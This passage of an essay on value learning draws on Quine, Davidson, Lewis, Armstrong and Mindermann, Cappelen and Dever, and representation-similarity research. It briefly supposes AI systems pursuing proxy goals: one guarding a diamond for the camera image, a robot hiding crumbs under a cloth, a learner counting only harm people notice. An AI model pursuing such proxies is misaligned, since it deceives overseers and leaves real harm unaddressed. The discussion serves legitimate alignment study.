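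Quine's account of how people learn the word "ouch" shows why shared starting points matter. Adults reward a child for saying it when they see a blow or a wince, and discourage it otherwise. The child then uses the word correctly for a stomach ache that nobody else can see. The training carries over to private cases because pain and its visible signs occurred together during training, and the child already feels the difference between pain and its absence. A learner that felt no pain could pass the same training and go on to say "ouch" only when it saw a blow.

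### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a result of this kind about values. They assume that a learner has an exact description of what a person would do in every situation. Its task is to divide this behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's mistakes and biases. A pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces that behaviour.

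Any reward function can be paired with some planner so that the two are compatible with the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output that behaviour.

Consider again the man who takes antibiotics for a cold. Suppose he has either a cold or a bacterial infection, and he always takes antibiotics rather than resting. Antibiotics cure the bacterial infection, and the cure is worth 1 to him. Their side effects are worth −0.2. All five accounts of him in the table predict his behaviour perfectly.

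| Account of the man | Cold: antibiotics / rest | Bacterial infection: antibiotics / rest | What a competent helper with these values would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to recover, but treats every illness as bacterial | −0.2 / 0 | 0.8 / 0 | Rest for a cold, antibiotics for an infection |
| Wants the reverse, treats every illness as bacterial and picks the worse option | 0.2 / 0 | −0.8 / 0 | Antibiotics for a cold, rest for an infection |
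| Wants antibiotics for their own sake and picks the better option | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Antibiotics for both |
| Hates antibiotics and picks the worse option | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Rest for both |
| Wants nothing and takes antibiotics regardless | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Anything |

There are only four ways to treat the two illnesses, and each is the best choice on one of these accounts. So a helper that knew exactly what the man does would still have no basis for choosing a treatment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier worst-case theorem, which shows that whatever a helper does, its result on some reward function will fall short of the best possible one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

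Observing him in more situations wouldn't help, because there is no limit on how odd a planner can be. Ratings have the same problem, because giving a rating is also behaviour. For any values and any pattern of ratings, some planner would produce those ratings from those values. Lang and Forré could recover a person's values from her scores only because they assumed that the learner knew what she believed.

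The man's concepts are part of his planner, so a learner that distinguishes the two illnesses has to count his use of a single concept, "infection", for both as one of his errors. A mismatch of concepts therefore adds to the uncertainty about which of a person's choices are mistakes.

### Why simplicity does not help

People would reject most of these accounts as far-fetched, so a learner might do well to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Such a program can produce the behaviour with one short extra step, which applies the planner to the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

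The last three accounts in the table are almost that short. We can build each from the behaviour with a few instructions, such as "give 1 point to whatever he does and 0 to everything else". The account on which he wants the reverse only adds two minus signs to the sensible one, one to the values and one to the planner. The two are therefore about the same length, and we can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

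*Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* (Bostrom, 1995) gives a similar example from translation. A program translates German into perfect English but puts "It is not the case that" before every sentence. It would still be very useful, because a secretary could delete the extra words. Similarly, reversed values do no harm while they stay with the reversed planner, but they become dangerous when a helper takes the values alone and pursues them competently.

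Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the degenerate ones. A sensible account has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and may change their minds when someone rewords the question. This makes the conjecture plausible, but the problem of reversed values doesn't depend on it. The problem does depend on using a reasonable programming language, since the sensible account could be the shortest in a contrived one.

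*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses the result in terms of information. If *R* is the reward function, *p* the planner, π the behaviour and H the uncertainty about each, then

H(*R*, *p*) > H(π).

The paper assumes that a learner could deduce a person's preferences if it knew both the behaviour and the planner. That is only partly true of the man with the cold. If he treats every illness as bacterial, the learner can deduce from his choices that he prefers antibiotics to rest for a bacterial infection, but not what he would want for a cold if he recognized one.

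### Charity

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they err that they can't have learned from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient. Philosophers who followed Quine had already proposed some assumptions of this kind.

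Donald Davidson, Quine's student, asked how an interpreter could work out what a stranger's sentences mean. *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) explains that the interpreter can't begin with detailed knowledge of the stranger's beliefs, so she has to work out beliefs and meanings together. This resembles finding a reward function and a planner together. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, by which the interpreter tries to make the stranger's behaviour as intelligible as possible. If the stranger says "Es regnet" while it is raining, she should assume that he believes it is raining, and can then test whether that is what his words mean.

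Charity easily rules out the interpretation that the man hates antibiotics and always picks the worse option. Davidson accepted that it doesn't rule out every alternative. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter could decide that she means green and is right, or that she means blue and has a false belief about emeralds. Davidson thought either choice was acceptable as long as the interpreter applied it consistently.

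This tolerance is harder to accept when someone will act on the interpretation. If the owner calls a table "clean" when a cloth is hiding crumbs on it, the robot could decide that "clean" means "has no visible crumbs", or that she has a false belief about the table. The robot would keep covering crumbs on the first interpretation and wipe them up on the second. Charity might even favour the first when the second is right, because the first makes what she says true.

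McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denied that interpretation requires charity. He argued that if it did, sceptical doubts about whether we know anything of the outside world would never arise, which he considered absurd. He denied only that charity is necessary, so a learner could still use it as a rule of thumb if people are in fact mostly sensible.

### All the physical facts

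Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter far more information. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of every particle in his body, his whole history and what would have happened if things had gone differently. He then asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means, not how anyone could find this out in practice.

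Facts about the man's brain could help show whether he wants antibiotics for their own sake. Suppose his choice depends on a brain state that predicts recovery, and he would not take the pills if something suppressed that state. This would count against his wanting them for their own sake, but only if we assume that a person's goals should match the causes of his choices. Lewis agreed that physical facts need principles of this kind to connect them with beliefs and desires, and he proposed six.

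One principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, a more careful version of charity, is that Karl and his interpreter should have roughly the same way of learning from evidence and the same basic values. The interpreter should also attribute to Karl the errors she would have made with his evidence and training. The remaining principles mostly concern his language, for example that he usually tries to speak truthfully.

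Lewis's principle of charity gives the right answer about the man with the cold because the interpreter is human. Most people want to recover from illness, hardly anyone wants antibiotics for their own sake, and someone without medical training could easily confuse the two illnesses. Lewis anticipated the objection that the interpreter would be relying on her own opinion of what Karl ought to want, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a good reply for a human interpreter, but an AI that followed the same principle but had different basic values would attribute those values to Karl.

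The AI could instead use the values that people generally share. Lewis moved in this direction in his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), where he said he had stated the problem too individualistically by leaving out others of Karl's kind. Studying many people would help the AI tell a common wish from a personal quirk. But it would have to interpret those people too, and an account that reverses everyone's values fits everyone's behaviour.

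Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. He thought it hopeless to deny that a language could have several good grammars that assign different meanings to its words but the same truth conditions to whole sentences. He also allowed that no account of a person might satisfy all the principles perfectly, leaving several reasonable compromises. One of his examples is the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two accounts that gave a person different beliefs and desires could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we hadn't found all the principles.

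Lewis may well be right, but he doesn't say how to find the missing principle, so his view doesn't help a learner that has found two such accounts. The thief case is probably the more realistic problem. People's cravings, habits and regrets often conflict, and whether a helper should lock up the cigarettes depends on which compromise it adopts between them.

### Natural properties

Hilary Putnam argued that adding principles could never settle what words refer to, since each new principle is made of words that also need interpreting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lewis's answer, on which the world helps determine what words refer to. Some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them really are of a kind, like pieces of gold and unlike grue things. When several interpretations fit how a speaker uses a word, the correct one picks out the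 most natural property. So "green" means green rather than grue, and "rabbit" refers to rabbits rather than undetached rabbit parts.

If naturalness is a feature of the world, then unlike charity, it should be the same for a learner and a teacher. But they also have to be able to recognize it. Lewis treated it as a primitive fact that certain properties are perfectly natural, which gives a learner no way to calculate which ones are. Natural latents are one attempt to supply a test, which two agents could apply if they agreed on the observations and on how to divide them up.

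In a passage that appears in Sacramento State's *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, Quine says the linguist chooses "rabbit" because she takes it for granted that the speaker is enough like her to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. An AI that represents the world as a series of video frames might have a short internal code for a rabbit stage and a long one for a rabbit that lasts for years. If it assumed that people were like itself, it would choose the translation manual that uses "rabbit stage" instead.

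A preference for natural properties could also mislead even a learner that recognized them perfectly. "Clean" may not be a very natural property, because it depends on what people eat off, what makes them ill and what disgusts them. "Has an even surface" is probably more natural, and it fits the robot's training cases too. The preference works best for words like "gold", where speakers intend to pick out a real kind of thing. With value words, people often care about a boundary because of what they do with it, even if it isn't a natural one.

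### Interpreting AI systems

People face the same problem in the opposite direction when they try to learn what an AI system believes and wants. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that finding a system's concepts isn't enough. The concepts "kill" and "humans" might be active in a system that aims to kill humans and also in one that aims not to. A system that believes a war has started differs greatly from one that has war as its goal. Chalmers therefore proposed "thought logging", which would produce a running list of a system's goals and judgments, with its degree of confidence in them.

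He presents this as a new form of radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour, and Lewis's had all the physical facts. Someone interpreting an AI system can start from its computational facts, such as its structure, weights and activity at each moment. For Lewis, complete knowledge of Karl was a thought experiment, but engineers can know nearly everything about a neural network's computations.

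To get from these facts to beliefs and goals, Chalmers draws on two common ideas about what makes an internal state represent something. One is that the state carries information about the thing, for instance if a pattern of activity appears whenever there is a cat in the picture. The other is that the system uses the state in ways directed at the thing, as it would if strengthening the pattern made the system look for cats. He thinks theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while theories based on use "often leave many indeterminacies". Many philosophers now combine the two ideas.

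*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, raises a problem that Quine's *Word and Object* would lead one to expect, which is that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. If so, a log of an AI's thoughts would depend partly on the choices of whoever designed the logging system, and there might be no unique sequence of thoughts to recover. The abstract concludes that researchers must either give up the idea that the best interpretation of a system determines what it thinks, or defend much stricter constraints on interpretation.

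The warning seems right in principle, but the abstract gives no example of two such logs. For the AI that guards a diamond, one log might read "Goal: the diamond stays in the vault" and another "Goal: the camera shows a diamond". Researchers could try to choose between them by changing the internal state that tracks the diamond, leaving the predicted video alone, and seeing whether the AI's plans changed. This would be far more informative than observing behaviour when the diamond and the video agree. But researchers would have to find that state first, which is difficult if the AI has no single variable for the diamond.

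### Which indeterminacy does harm

Davidson compared the indeterminacy of reference to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The two scales assign different numbers to the same temperature, and both are correct. Similarly, adding 10 to every reward in a reward function, or doubling them all, leaves a person's preferences unchanged. For a learner, indeterminacy can do harm only if the rival accounts recommend different acts.

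Whether the difference between rabbits and rabbit stages matters depends on how the learner uses them. Suppose a speaker asks for as many gavagais as possible, and an AI can keep either one rabbit alive for ten years or two rabbits alive for one year each. If it counts rabbits, it will choose the two rabbits. If it counts stages that each last a year, it will choose the single rabbit, which provides ten stages instead of two.

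A complete manual would prevent this. It would translate "the same gavagai" as "a stage of the same rabbit", and it would also translate "how many gavagais" so that the count came to one for the long-lived rabbit and two for the others. Bostrom says Quine's rival manuals work individually but not in combination. The AI goes wrong by combining them, taking "gavagai" from one manual and "how many" from another. A value learner runs the same risk whenever it takes a concept from its model of the teacher and uses it in its own planner.

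In other cases, the learner does harm even if it keeps to one account throughout. The reversed account of the man with antibiotics is internally consistent, and so is the account that the robot's owner only wants her table to look clean. Bostrom thought that the indeterminacy of translation comes in degrees and probably isn't very great. That may be true of values too, but a learner looking for the best plan can search exactly those cases where the accounts differ most.

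Suppose the learner has narrowed the possibilities to two accounts of what the man wants, either to recover or to have antibiotics for their own sake. If he has a bacterial infection, both accounts recommend antibiotics, so the learner doesn't need to choose between them. If he has a cold, it does need to choose, because antibiotics won't help him recover. Asking him won't settle this, because he will request antibiotics on either account. The learner could explain the difference between bacteria and viruses and then ask again, but to rely on his new answer it has to assume that what he wants after the explanation is a better guide to his values than what he wanted before.

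## Whether a mind could have concepts we cannot translate

A doctor could teach the man with the cold to distinguish bacteria from viruses, using words he already knows. Some philosophers have held that two minds could differ so deeply that no such explanation would work. Each would organize its experience through its own system of concepts, called a conceptual scheme, and the beliefs and wishes of one would have no counterpart in the other. The mind of an AI as alien as the one Yudkowsky described in 2022 would presumably differ from ours in this way.

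Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that the idea of a mind with concepts we cannot translate makes no sense. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems might have meanings that people can't translate, and look for ways to communicate with these systems anyway.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson was suspicious of the usual examples of untranslatable concepts. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that the Hopi language contained a view of the world that could not be matched with the English one, but he explained the meaning of Hopi sentences in English. A difference may be striking, but it isn't a failure of translation if someone can explain it this way.

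Davidson makes the claim testable by tying schemes to languages. Two people share a scheme if each can translate the other's language, so a wholly different scheme would be a language with no significant part that we could translate. Anyone who believes in such a language needs some way to tell that it is a language. Davidson finds two suggestions in the literature, that a language organizes the world (or our experience of it) and that a language fits the world (or our experience of it).

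Organizing a closet means arranging the things in it, such as shoes and shirts. Someone told to organize the closet itself and leave those things alone wouldn't know what to do. Similarly, a language can organize the world only by sorting the things in it. To say that aliens sort things differently, we have to say which things they sort, so they must recognize many of the same objects as we do. The same is true of experience, which has to consist of events like stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe before a language can sort it.

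Only whole sentences can fit the evidence, and a theory fits if the evidence confirms it. The evidence here must include everything anyone could ever observe, and Davidson thinks fitting all of it is the same as being true. An alien scheme would therefore be a language whose sentences are largely true but which we can't translate.

The last step is that we don't understand truth apart from translation. Davidson relies on a test by the logician Alfred Tarski, which requires a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement like this one for every sentence:

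"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence into English. We couldn't complete a single such statement for an untranslatable language, so Davidson concludes that we have no idea what it would mean for that language's sentences to be largely true.

### When only part of a language resists translation

Davidson treats partial failures of translation more briefly. Suppose you and a friend watch a ketch sail past and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. Your friend may have mistaken the boat, but if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently from you. You can work this out only because you agree about so much else, such as what boats and masts are.

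Davidson thinks the principle of charity commits an interpreter to wide agreement with the speaker, and any disagreement shows up against that background. No general rule settles whether a difference lies in someone's concepts or in their beliefs, so we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours. Davidson doesn't conclude that everyone shares one conceptual scheme, because if it makes no sense to call schemes different, it makes no sense to call them the same.

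If he is right, nobody could discover that a learner was wholly alien. Either people can interpret most of what it says, or they have no reason to think it is saying anything. But he accepts that one language may have simple words with no match in another, as long as both languages pick out the same objects. Even this much mismatch can make value learning go wrong. A teacher and a learner who agree about 9,990 of 10,000 sentences agree widely, but the ten exceptions could all be about what harms people.

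The yawl example also suggests a way to find such exceptions. If the household robot calls a table clean while a cloth is hiding crumbs, its owner can tell it about the crumbs. If it still calls the table clean, it probably uses the word differently than she does. This works only for cases she thinks to raise.

### Objections to Davidson

A common objection is that Davidson confuses having evidence of a language with the language existing. *Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes*, a set of notes from Georgetown University, calls this a hidden verificationist premise, the assumption that a claim nobody could check is meaningless. Martians could be speaking a language even if we would never recognize it as one.

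Davidson has an answer that doesn't depend on evidence. He holds that the usual causes of a belief help determine what it is about. Lepore (1998), in *Conceptual schemes*, explains that this limits how far other people's beliefs can differ from ours, whether or not anyone interprets them. If rabbits normally cause a certain belief, it is hard for that belief to be about something wholly unlike a rabbit. This argument is better than the one from translation, but the theory of belief content it depends on may not hold for every kind of mind.

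Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), compared us with people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They can't grasp some truths that we can, and beings as far above us as we are above them might grasp truths we never could. Nagel thought Davidson had to deny this possibility, and called him an idealist for limiting what exists to what people could conceive.

Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, replies that Nagel has only explained why his own view is the intuitive one. Philosophers who reject that view know this and think their reasons outweigh it. Nagel's comparison is about people who lack certain concepts, but Edward adds that someone can fail to understand a truth without lacking any concept. He imagines a child who knows the rules of chess but will never understand an explanation of how one player could force checkmate in four moves, even though it uses only concepts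 the child has, such as a king and a move. Davidson could therefore accept that some truths are beyond our understanding and still hold that our language can state them all.

The chess example suggests that a good translation may not be enough to supervise an AI. A learner might explain its plan for the vault entirely in its teacher's words, and the teacher might still be unable to tell whether the plan protects the diamond.

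Davidson himself discussed a further objection, that small differences between languages could add up to an untranslatable one. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they told us they were, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them.

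Davidson's reply seems weaker if we could check each step. Imagine a series of AI systems, each able to express 99 per cent of the distinctions that the one before it could. The loss at each step would be hard to notice, and people could test neighbouring systems against each other. After 70 steps, only about half of the original distinctions would remain. This seems intelligible, though it is a gradual loss rather than the complete break that Davidson was attacking.

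### A data miner and a map-maker

Cappelen and Dever begin with a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, crime reports, traffic records and social media posts. It finds a factor that it treats as crucial, and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a known parasite, or it might cut across all our categories, including "disease" and "violence", so that we wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for.

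In this fairly mild case, the system sorts things by whether they have the factor, as we do with any descriptive word. People might learn the category from examples or find a similar one of their own.

The other example is an AI that makes maps and is free to improve its methods. It adopts projections that people find unnatural, mixes spatial distances with dates and political relations, and lets the meaning of each symbol depend on all the others. In the end nobody can read the maps, or even say which part of a map names a place and which part describes it.

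A follower of Quine and Davidson might object that an interpreter can always produce some translation. Cappelen and Dever give two replies. First, the interpreter may recognize that a system is sorting objects intelligently but find no human category that matches how it sorts them. Second, the interpreter may be unable to begin, because Quine and Davidson's method works by attributing beliefs and desires, and an AI system may have neither.

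The first reply is right, but Davidson could accept it. We know that the data miner sorts patients and birds because we share those concepts with it, so this is a local failure of the kind he allowed. The second reply goes further, but seems most convincing for a system that only classifies data. A learner that searches for plans has something much like a goal, which an interpreter can start from. These are also the learners that people in value learning worry about.

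### What makes a word mean what it does

Cappelen and Dever distinguish alien contents from an alien metasemantics. A content is what a word or an internal state means, and metasemantics concerns the facts that give it that meaning. On one well-known theory, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers leads back from us to the people who first used the name for him. If people had had different habits, other facts could have fixed what their names meant.

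The facts that determine what the language model GPT-3's words mean might be the conventions of English speakers. They might also include how Common Crawl, the archive that supplied much of its training text, selected and stored web pages. Either set of facts could in principle give the words ordinary meanings or strange ones, so a system's meanings could be familiar even if the facts that determine them are alien, or the reverse.

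There has to be some limit on which facts can determine meaning. Cappelen and Dever imagine a man who claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because rocks get their meanings from the position of their quartz crystals. To rule this out, they point out that people use contents to explain actions and to judge whether someone is reasoning well. An alien theory of meaning should give an AI's states contents with a similar use, which the rock's supposed contents lack.

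This distinction weakens Davidson's argument from causes. He may be right about what fixes the content of human beliefs but wrong to extend that account to a system with a different history. But Cappelen and Dever establish only that an alien metasemantics is possible, as they say. They describe much of the paper as exploratory and don't show that any existing system has such a metasemantics.

### Bridging and integration

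If a concept has no translation, people can look for a suitably related concept of their own, which Cappelen and Dever call bridging. The simplest bridge is similarity, which lets two people talk about Aristotle even if they don't think of him in exactly the same way. Another is overlap, as when a description of a painting captures only part of what the painting shows. A bridge can also connect two contents with similar functions. "Ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, but a listener can treat it as "I am in pain" and respond sensibly.

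Alternatively, people can acquire the alien concept, which Cappelen and Dever call integration. Suppose the data miner flashes a red light whenever it detects its factor, and people introduce the word "gloobish". They could easily define it as "has whatever feature makes the red light flash", but this would teach them nothing about the feature. It would be better if "gloobish" meant the feature itself, just as "gold" means gold for people who rely on experts to identify it. For that, they would need to stand in the right relation to the system. Talking with it for a while might be enough if its words get their meanings from causal contact, but integration might be impossible if those meanings come from shared conventions of honesty and trust.

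Value learning reverses the roles, because the learner has to acquire the teacher's concept. Cappelen and Dever consider an instruction based on Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. A system without the concepts of injury and harm can't understand this instruction as people mean it. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking among the system's own concepts for one that depends on facts about human flourishing, or that plays a role like the one the concept of harm plays for people.

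A translation between concepts that is good enough for conversation may be too inaccurate for value learning. Suppose the system's nearest concept to harm is damage to the body. This covers broken bones and burns, so the system and its teacher could discuss accidents for years without confusion. But keeping everyone sedated in padded rooms would prevent much bodily damage, and a system that searched hard for ways to reduce such damage would probably find a plan like this.

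Integration by definition has a different weakness. A learner could define "harm" as "whatever people call harm", just as people could define "gloobish" by the red light. The learner would then be a human simulator, and harm that nobody noticed wouldn't count. It needs the other kind of deference, in which "harm" means harm itself and people's judgments are evidence about it. Cappelen and Dever explain why this is better but can't say what would bring it about, partly because they doubt that deference works between people and machines as it does among people.

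A learner with strange, fine-grained concepts might still be able to build the concept of harm out of them, as a birdwatcher can build the category "small brown bird". It therefore seems too strong to claim that we must settle whether an AI's contents are alien before we can think about aligning it.

### Strange ways of classifying

Some strange vocabularies translate perfectly into ours. In *Dividing Reality* (1993), the philosopher Eli Hirsch asked what, if anything, is wrong with them. His invented word "gricular" applies to anything that is green or circular. Speakers who also had words for "green or not circular" and "circular or not green" could say everything we say with "green" and "circular". To say that something is green, they would say that it is both gricular and "green or not circular". They would make no mistakes about the world, so it is hard to explain why their words are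 worse than ours.

As with "grue", the choice of basic words matters when one mind has to learn from another. Suppose a robot has basic words for "clean or cold", "clean or warm" and "dirty or cold", and prefers the shortest rule that fits its evidence. Its owner approves of a clean, cold plate and rejects a dirty, warm one. The only one-word rule that fits is "clean or cold", so the robot will also approve of a dirty, cold plate. A learner with basic words for "clean" and "cold" would find that both fit and are equally short, which would give it a reason to ask. If the owner also rejects a dirty, cold plate, the robot's shortest rule becomes "both 'clean or cold' and 'clean or warm'", which is equivalent to "clean".

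The robot's words describe the plates as well as the owner's do. They are worse only for learning what she wants, and her words would be just as inconvenient for learning the wishes of someone who thought like the robot. A learner can therefore need extra feedback even when its concepts and the teacher's translate perfectly. One more plate was enough here, but the learner could need much more feedback if the teacher's concept took a thousand of its words to express.

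Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, calls one language alien relative to another if it has added elements that make it structurally different in meaning (*Three Kinds of Alienness*, 2024). It must have new kinds of expression, or new ways of combining them, not just a new word for a new category. Eklund's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* discusses a language invented by the writer Jorge Luis Borges that has no noun for the moon. In it, "The moon rose above the river" becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". Though odd, this language doesn't qualify as alien because it still uses verbs.

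Mahant (2025), in a review of Eklund's 2024 book *Alien Structure* that shares its title, reports that Eklund thinks alien languages are possible mainly because it would be a miracle if the languages familiar to us included every possible kind. This is a reasonable argument for possibility, but it gives no reason to expect an AI trained on human text to have such a language.

Eklund also cautions that a map may represent the same fact as a sentence, for instance that the church is north of the river, even though the two look very different. On this view, the AI's unreadable maps might be only a strange notation for familiar facts. Unreadability alone doesn't show that the AI in Cappelen and Dever's example has concepts we cannot translate, since a well-encrypted letter is unreadable too.

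Eklund considers someone who hears angels use an unknown expression and lets "F" refer to whatever it represents. He thinks this would let us describe what the angels represent without representing it as they do. Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, disagrees, arguing that we could in principle also stipulate that our word has whatever logical form theirs has, so nothing in human language prevents us from matching the angels. We might still lack their understanding. For Richardson, a language is alien if grasping it directly takes mental resources that people don't use for their own languages.

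Richardson admits that such stipulations may be impossible in practice, which limits their use to a value learner. His point about understanding is more useful. A learner could have a word that refers to harm, and know that it does, without being able to think about harm the way people do. Whether that matters depends on whether the learner can still recognize new cases of harm.

According to Richardson, Eklund also allows that an alien language might describe the basic structure of reality better than ours. That would make it good for physics, but not necessarily for stating what people want, since their wants concern friends and fair shares whether or not these are part of that basic structure.

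### A learner that already speaks English

Language models raise the question in an unusual form because they produce fluent text in the teacher's language. Cappelen and Dever warn that fluency alone proves little, since a system may print "Lucie is high risk" without meaning that Lucie is high risk. Mahant draws a similar worry from Eklund's treatment of maps. If very different symbols can express the same content, the same symbols might also express very different contents, and aliens could utter our sentences but mean something else.

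In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson uses Davidson to argue against one version of the idea that a mind could have concepts we cannot translate, M. Beatrice Fazi's proposal that a language model builds a self-contained world. Denson argues that we notice a model's false statements only because we take most of its output to be about the same things we talk about. He concludes that its words concern the one world we all share.

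Denson seems right about most of the vocabulary. If a model's words had wholly different meanings from ours, it would be very surprising for its answers about boats and infections to keep making sense. But this evidence is strongest for words that come up often in cases people can check, and much weaker for what a model would count as harm in a situation nobody has described.

Denson also points out that no one translates between a model's sentences and the numbers it computes with. He doesn't consider this a failure of translation, because the computer isn't using a language any more than a brain's electrical activity is. That protects Davidson's argument but limits its use to a teacher, because the learner uses those computations to choose its plans, and they may rank tables by something other than what its word "clean" means.

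Davidson's interpreter would consider both what the robot says and what it does. Suppose the robot explains "clean" as well as its owner could and agrees that a table with hidden crumbs is dirty, but keeps covering crumbs with cloths. The natural interpretation is that it has its owner's concept but doesn't want clean tables.

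## Do AI systems converge on the same representations?

Researchers can give two neural networks the same inputs and compare their internal activations. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, networks with different designs and training data should organize those inputs in similar ways. Researchers might then be able to locate a concept in one network and transfer it to another. Wide disagreement among networks would count against the hypothesis, though agreement wouldn't prove that they share people's concepts.

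### How to compare two networks

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation of that input. To compare networks, researchers look at which inputs each one represents similarly. They can't compare the lists directly, because the lists may differ in length and the same position may mean different things in different networks.

Suppose two household robots use networks that place six states of a dining table along a line. (A real network would use hundreds or thousands of numbers for each state instead of one.)

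| State of the table | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Wiped | 0 | 0 |
| Polished | 1 | 1 |
| Cloth over crumbs | 3 | 6 |
| Newspaper over crumbs | 4 | 7 |
| Crumbs | 9 | 9 |
| Spilled jam | 10 | 10 |

One common measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average share of each item's *k* closest neighbours that are the same in both networks. With *k* = 1 the score is 1, because every table has the same closest neighbour in both networks. With *k* = 2, the covered tables' neighbours differ between the networks. The cloth's neighbours are the newspaper and the polished table in network A, but the newspaper and the crumbs in network B. Altogether the networks share 10 of 12 neighbours, so the score is 0.83. Two unrelated networks would average 0.4, since each list contains two of the other five tables.

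Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes account of all the items at once. For each network, researchers subtract the average representation and then build a grid, *K*, that records how similar every item is to every other. The score is

CKA = ⟨*K*ᴬ, *K*ᴮ⟩ / (‖*K*ᴬ‖ × ‖*K*ᴮ‖),

where the top line multiplies matching entries of the two grids and adds up the products, and the bottom line adjusts for the size of the entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and rotating or evenly stretching either network's space doesn't change it. When each item has only one number, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation, which is 0.86 for the six tables.

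The two networks score high on both measures. But suppose the owner tells each robot only that the polished table is clean and the table with crumbs is dirty, and the robot gives every other table the label of whichever of these two is closer in its network. In network A, the table with the cloth is 2 from the polished table and 6 from the table with crumbs, so the robot labels it clean. In network B, the distances are 5 and 3, so the robot labels it dirty.

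### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data, for different purposes, or from images instead of text. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Images and sentences are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks learn to represent the reality that produces them.

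Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of convergence. The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them, so broad training leaves networks less room to differ. Larger networks can also get closer to the best representation, if there is one. Finally, networks tend to find simple solutions, and the researchers expect this tendency to grow stronger with size.

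They first compared 78 vision models and found that models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had more similar representations than weaker models did. They then compared vision models, which were given only pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, which were given only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its ten nearest neighbours for each caption matched the vision model's neighbours for the corresponding picture.

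The highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference between the models.

Huh and colleagues also supported the hypothesis with a mathematical argument about idealized learners, which assumes that a picture and its caption each preserve everything about the event they record. Something like this seems to hold for colours. A map of colours based on which ones appear together in pictures looks much like one based on text. But it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example they credit to a reviewer. Many value concepts are closer to free speech than to colour, so we may learn little about them from convergence between image and text models.

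Networks could also converge because their builders make similar choices, regardless of the structure of the world. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often aim for humanlike systems and choose designs that suit the available hardware.

### How size inflates the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on some similarity measures even if their representations have nothing in common.

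One reason is width, which is how many numbers a network uses to represent each item. When width is large compared with the number of items, unrelated representations match fairly well on CKA by chance. In the comparison of vision and language models, some networks had a width eight times the number of items. Neighbour overlap is much less affected, because its chance level depends only on how many neighbours and items there are.

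The other reason is that networks have many layers, each with its own representation. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two networks with 24 and 32 layers, that makes 768 comparisons, any of which could match well by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer went with their pictures, and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. Many repetitions show how high a score can get by luck. If *s* is the real score and *t* is a threshold that shuffled scores exceed at most about 5 per cent of the time, the calibrated score is

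(*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*),

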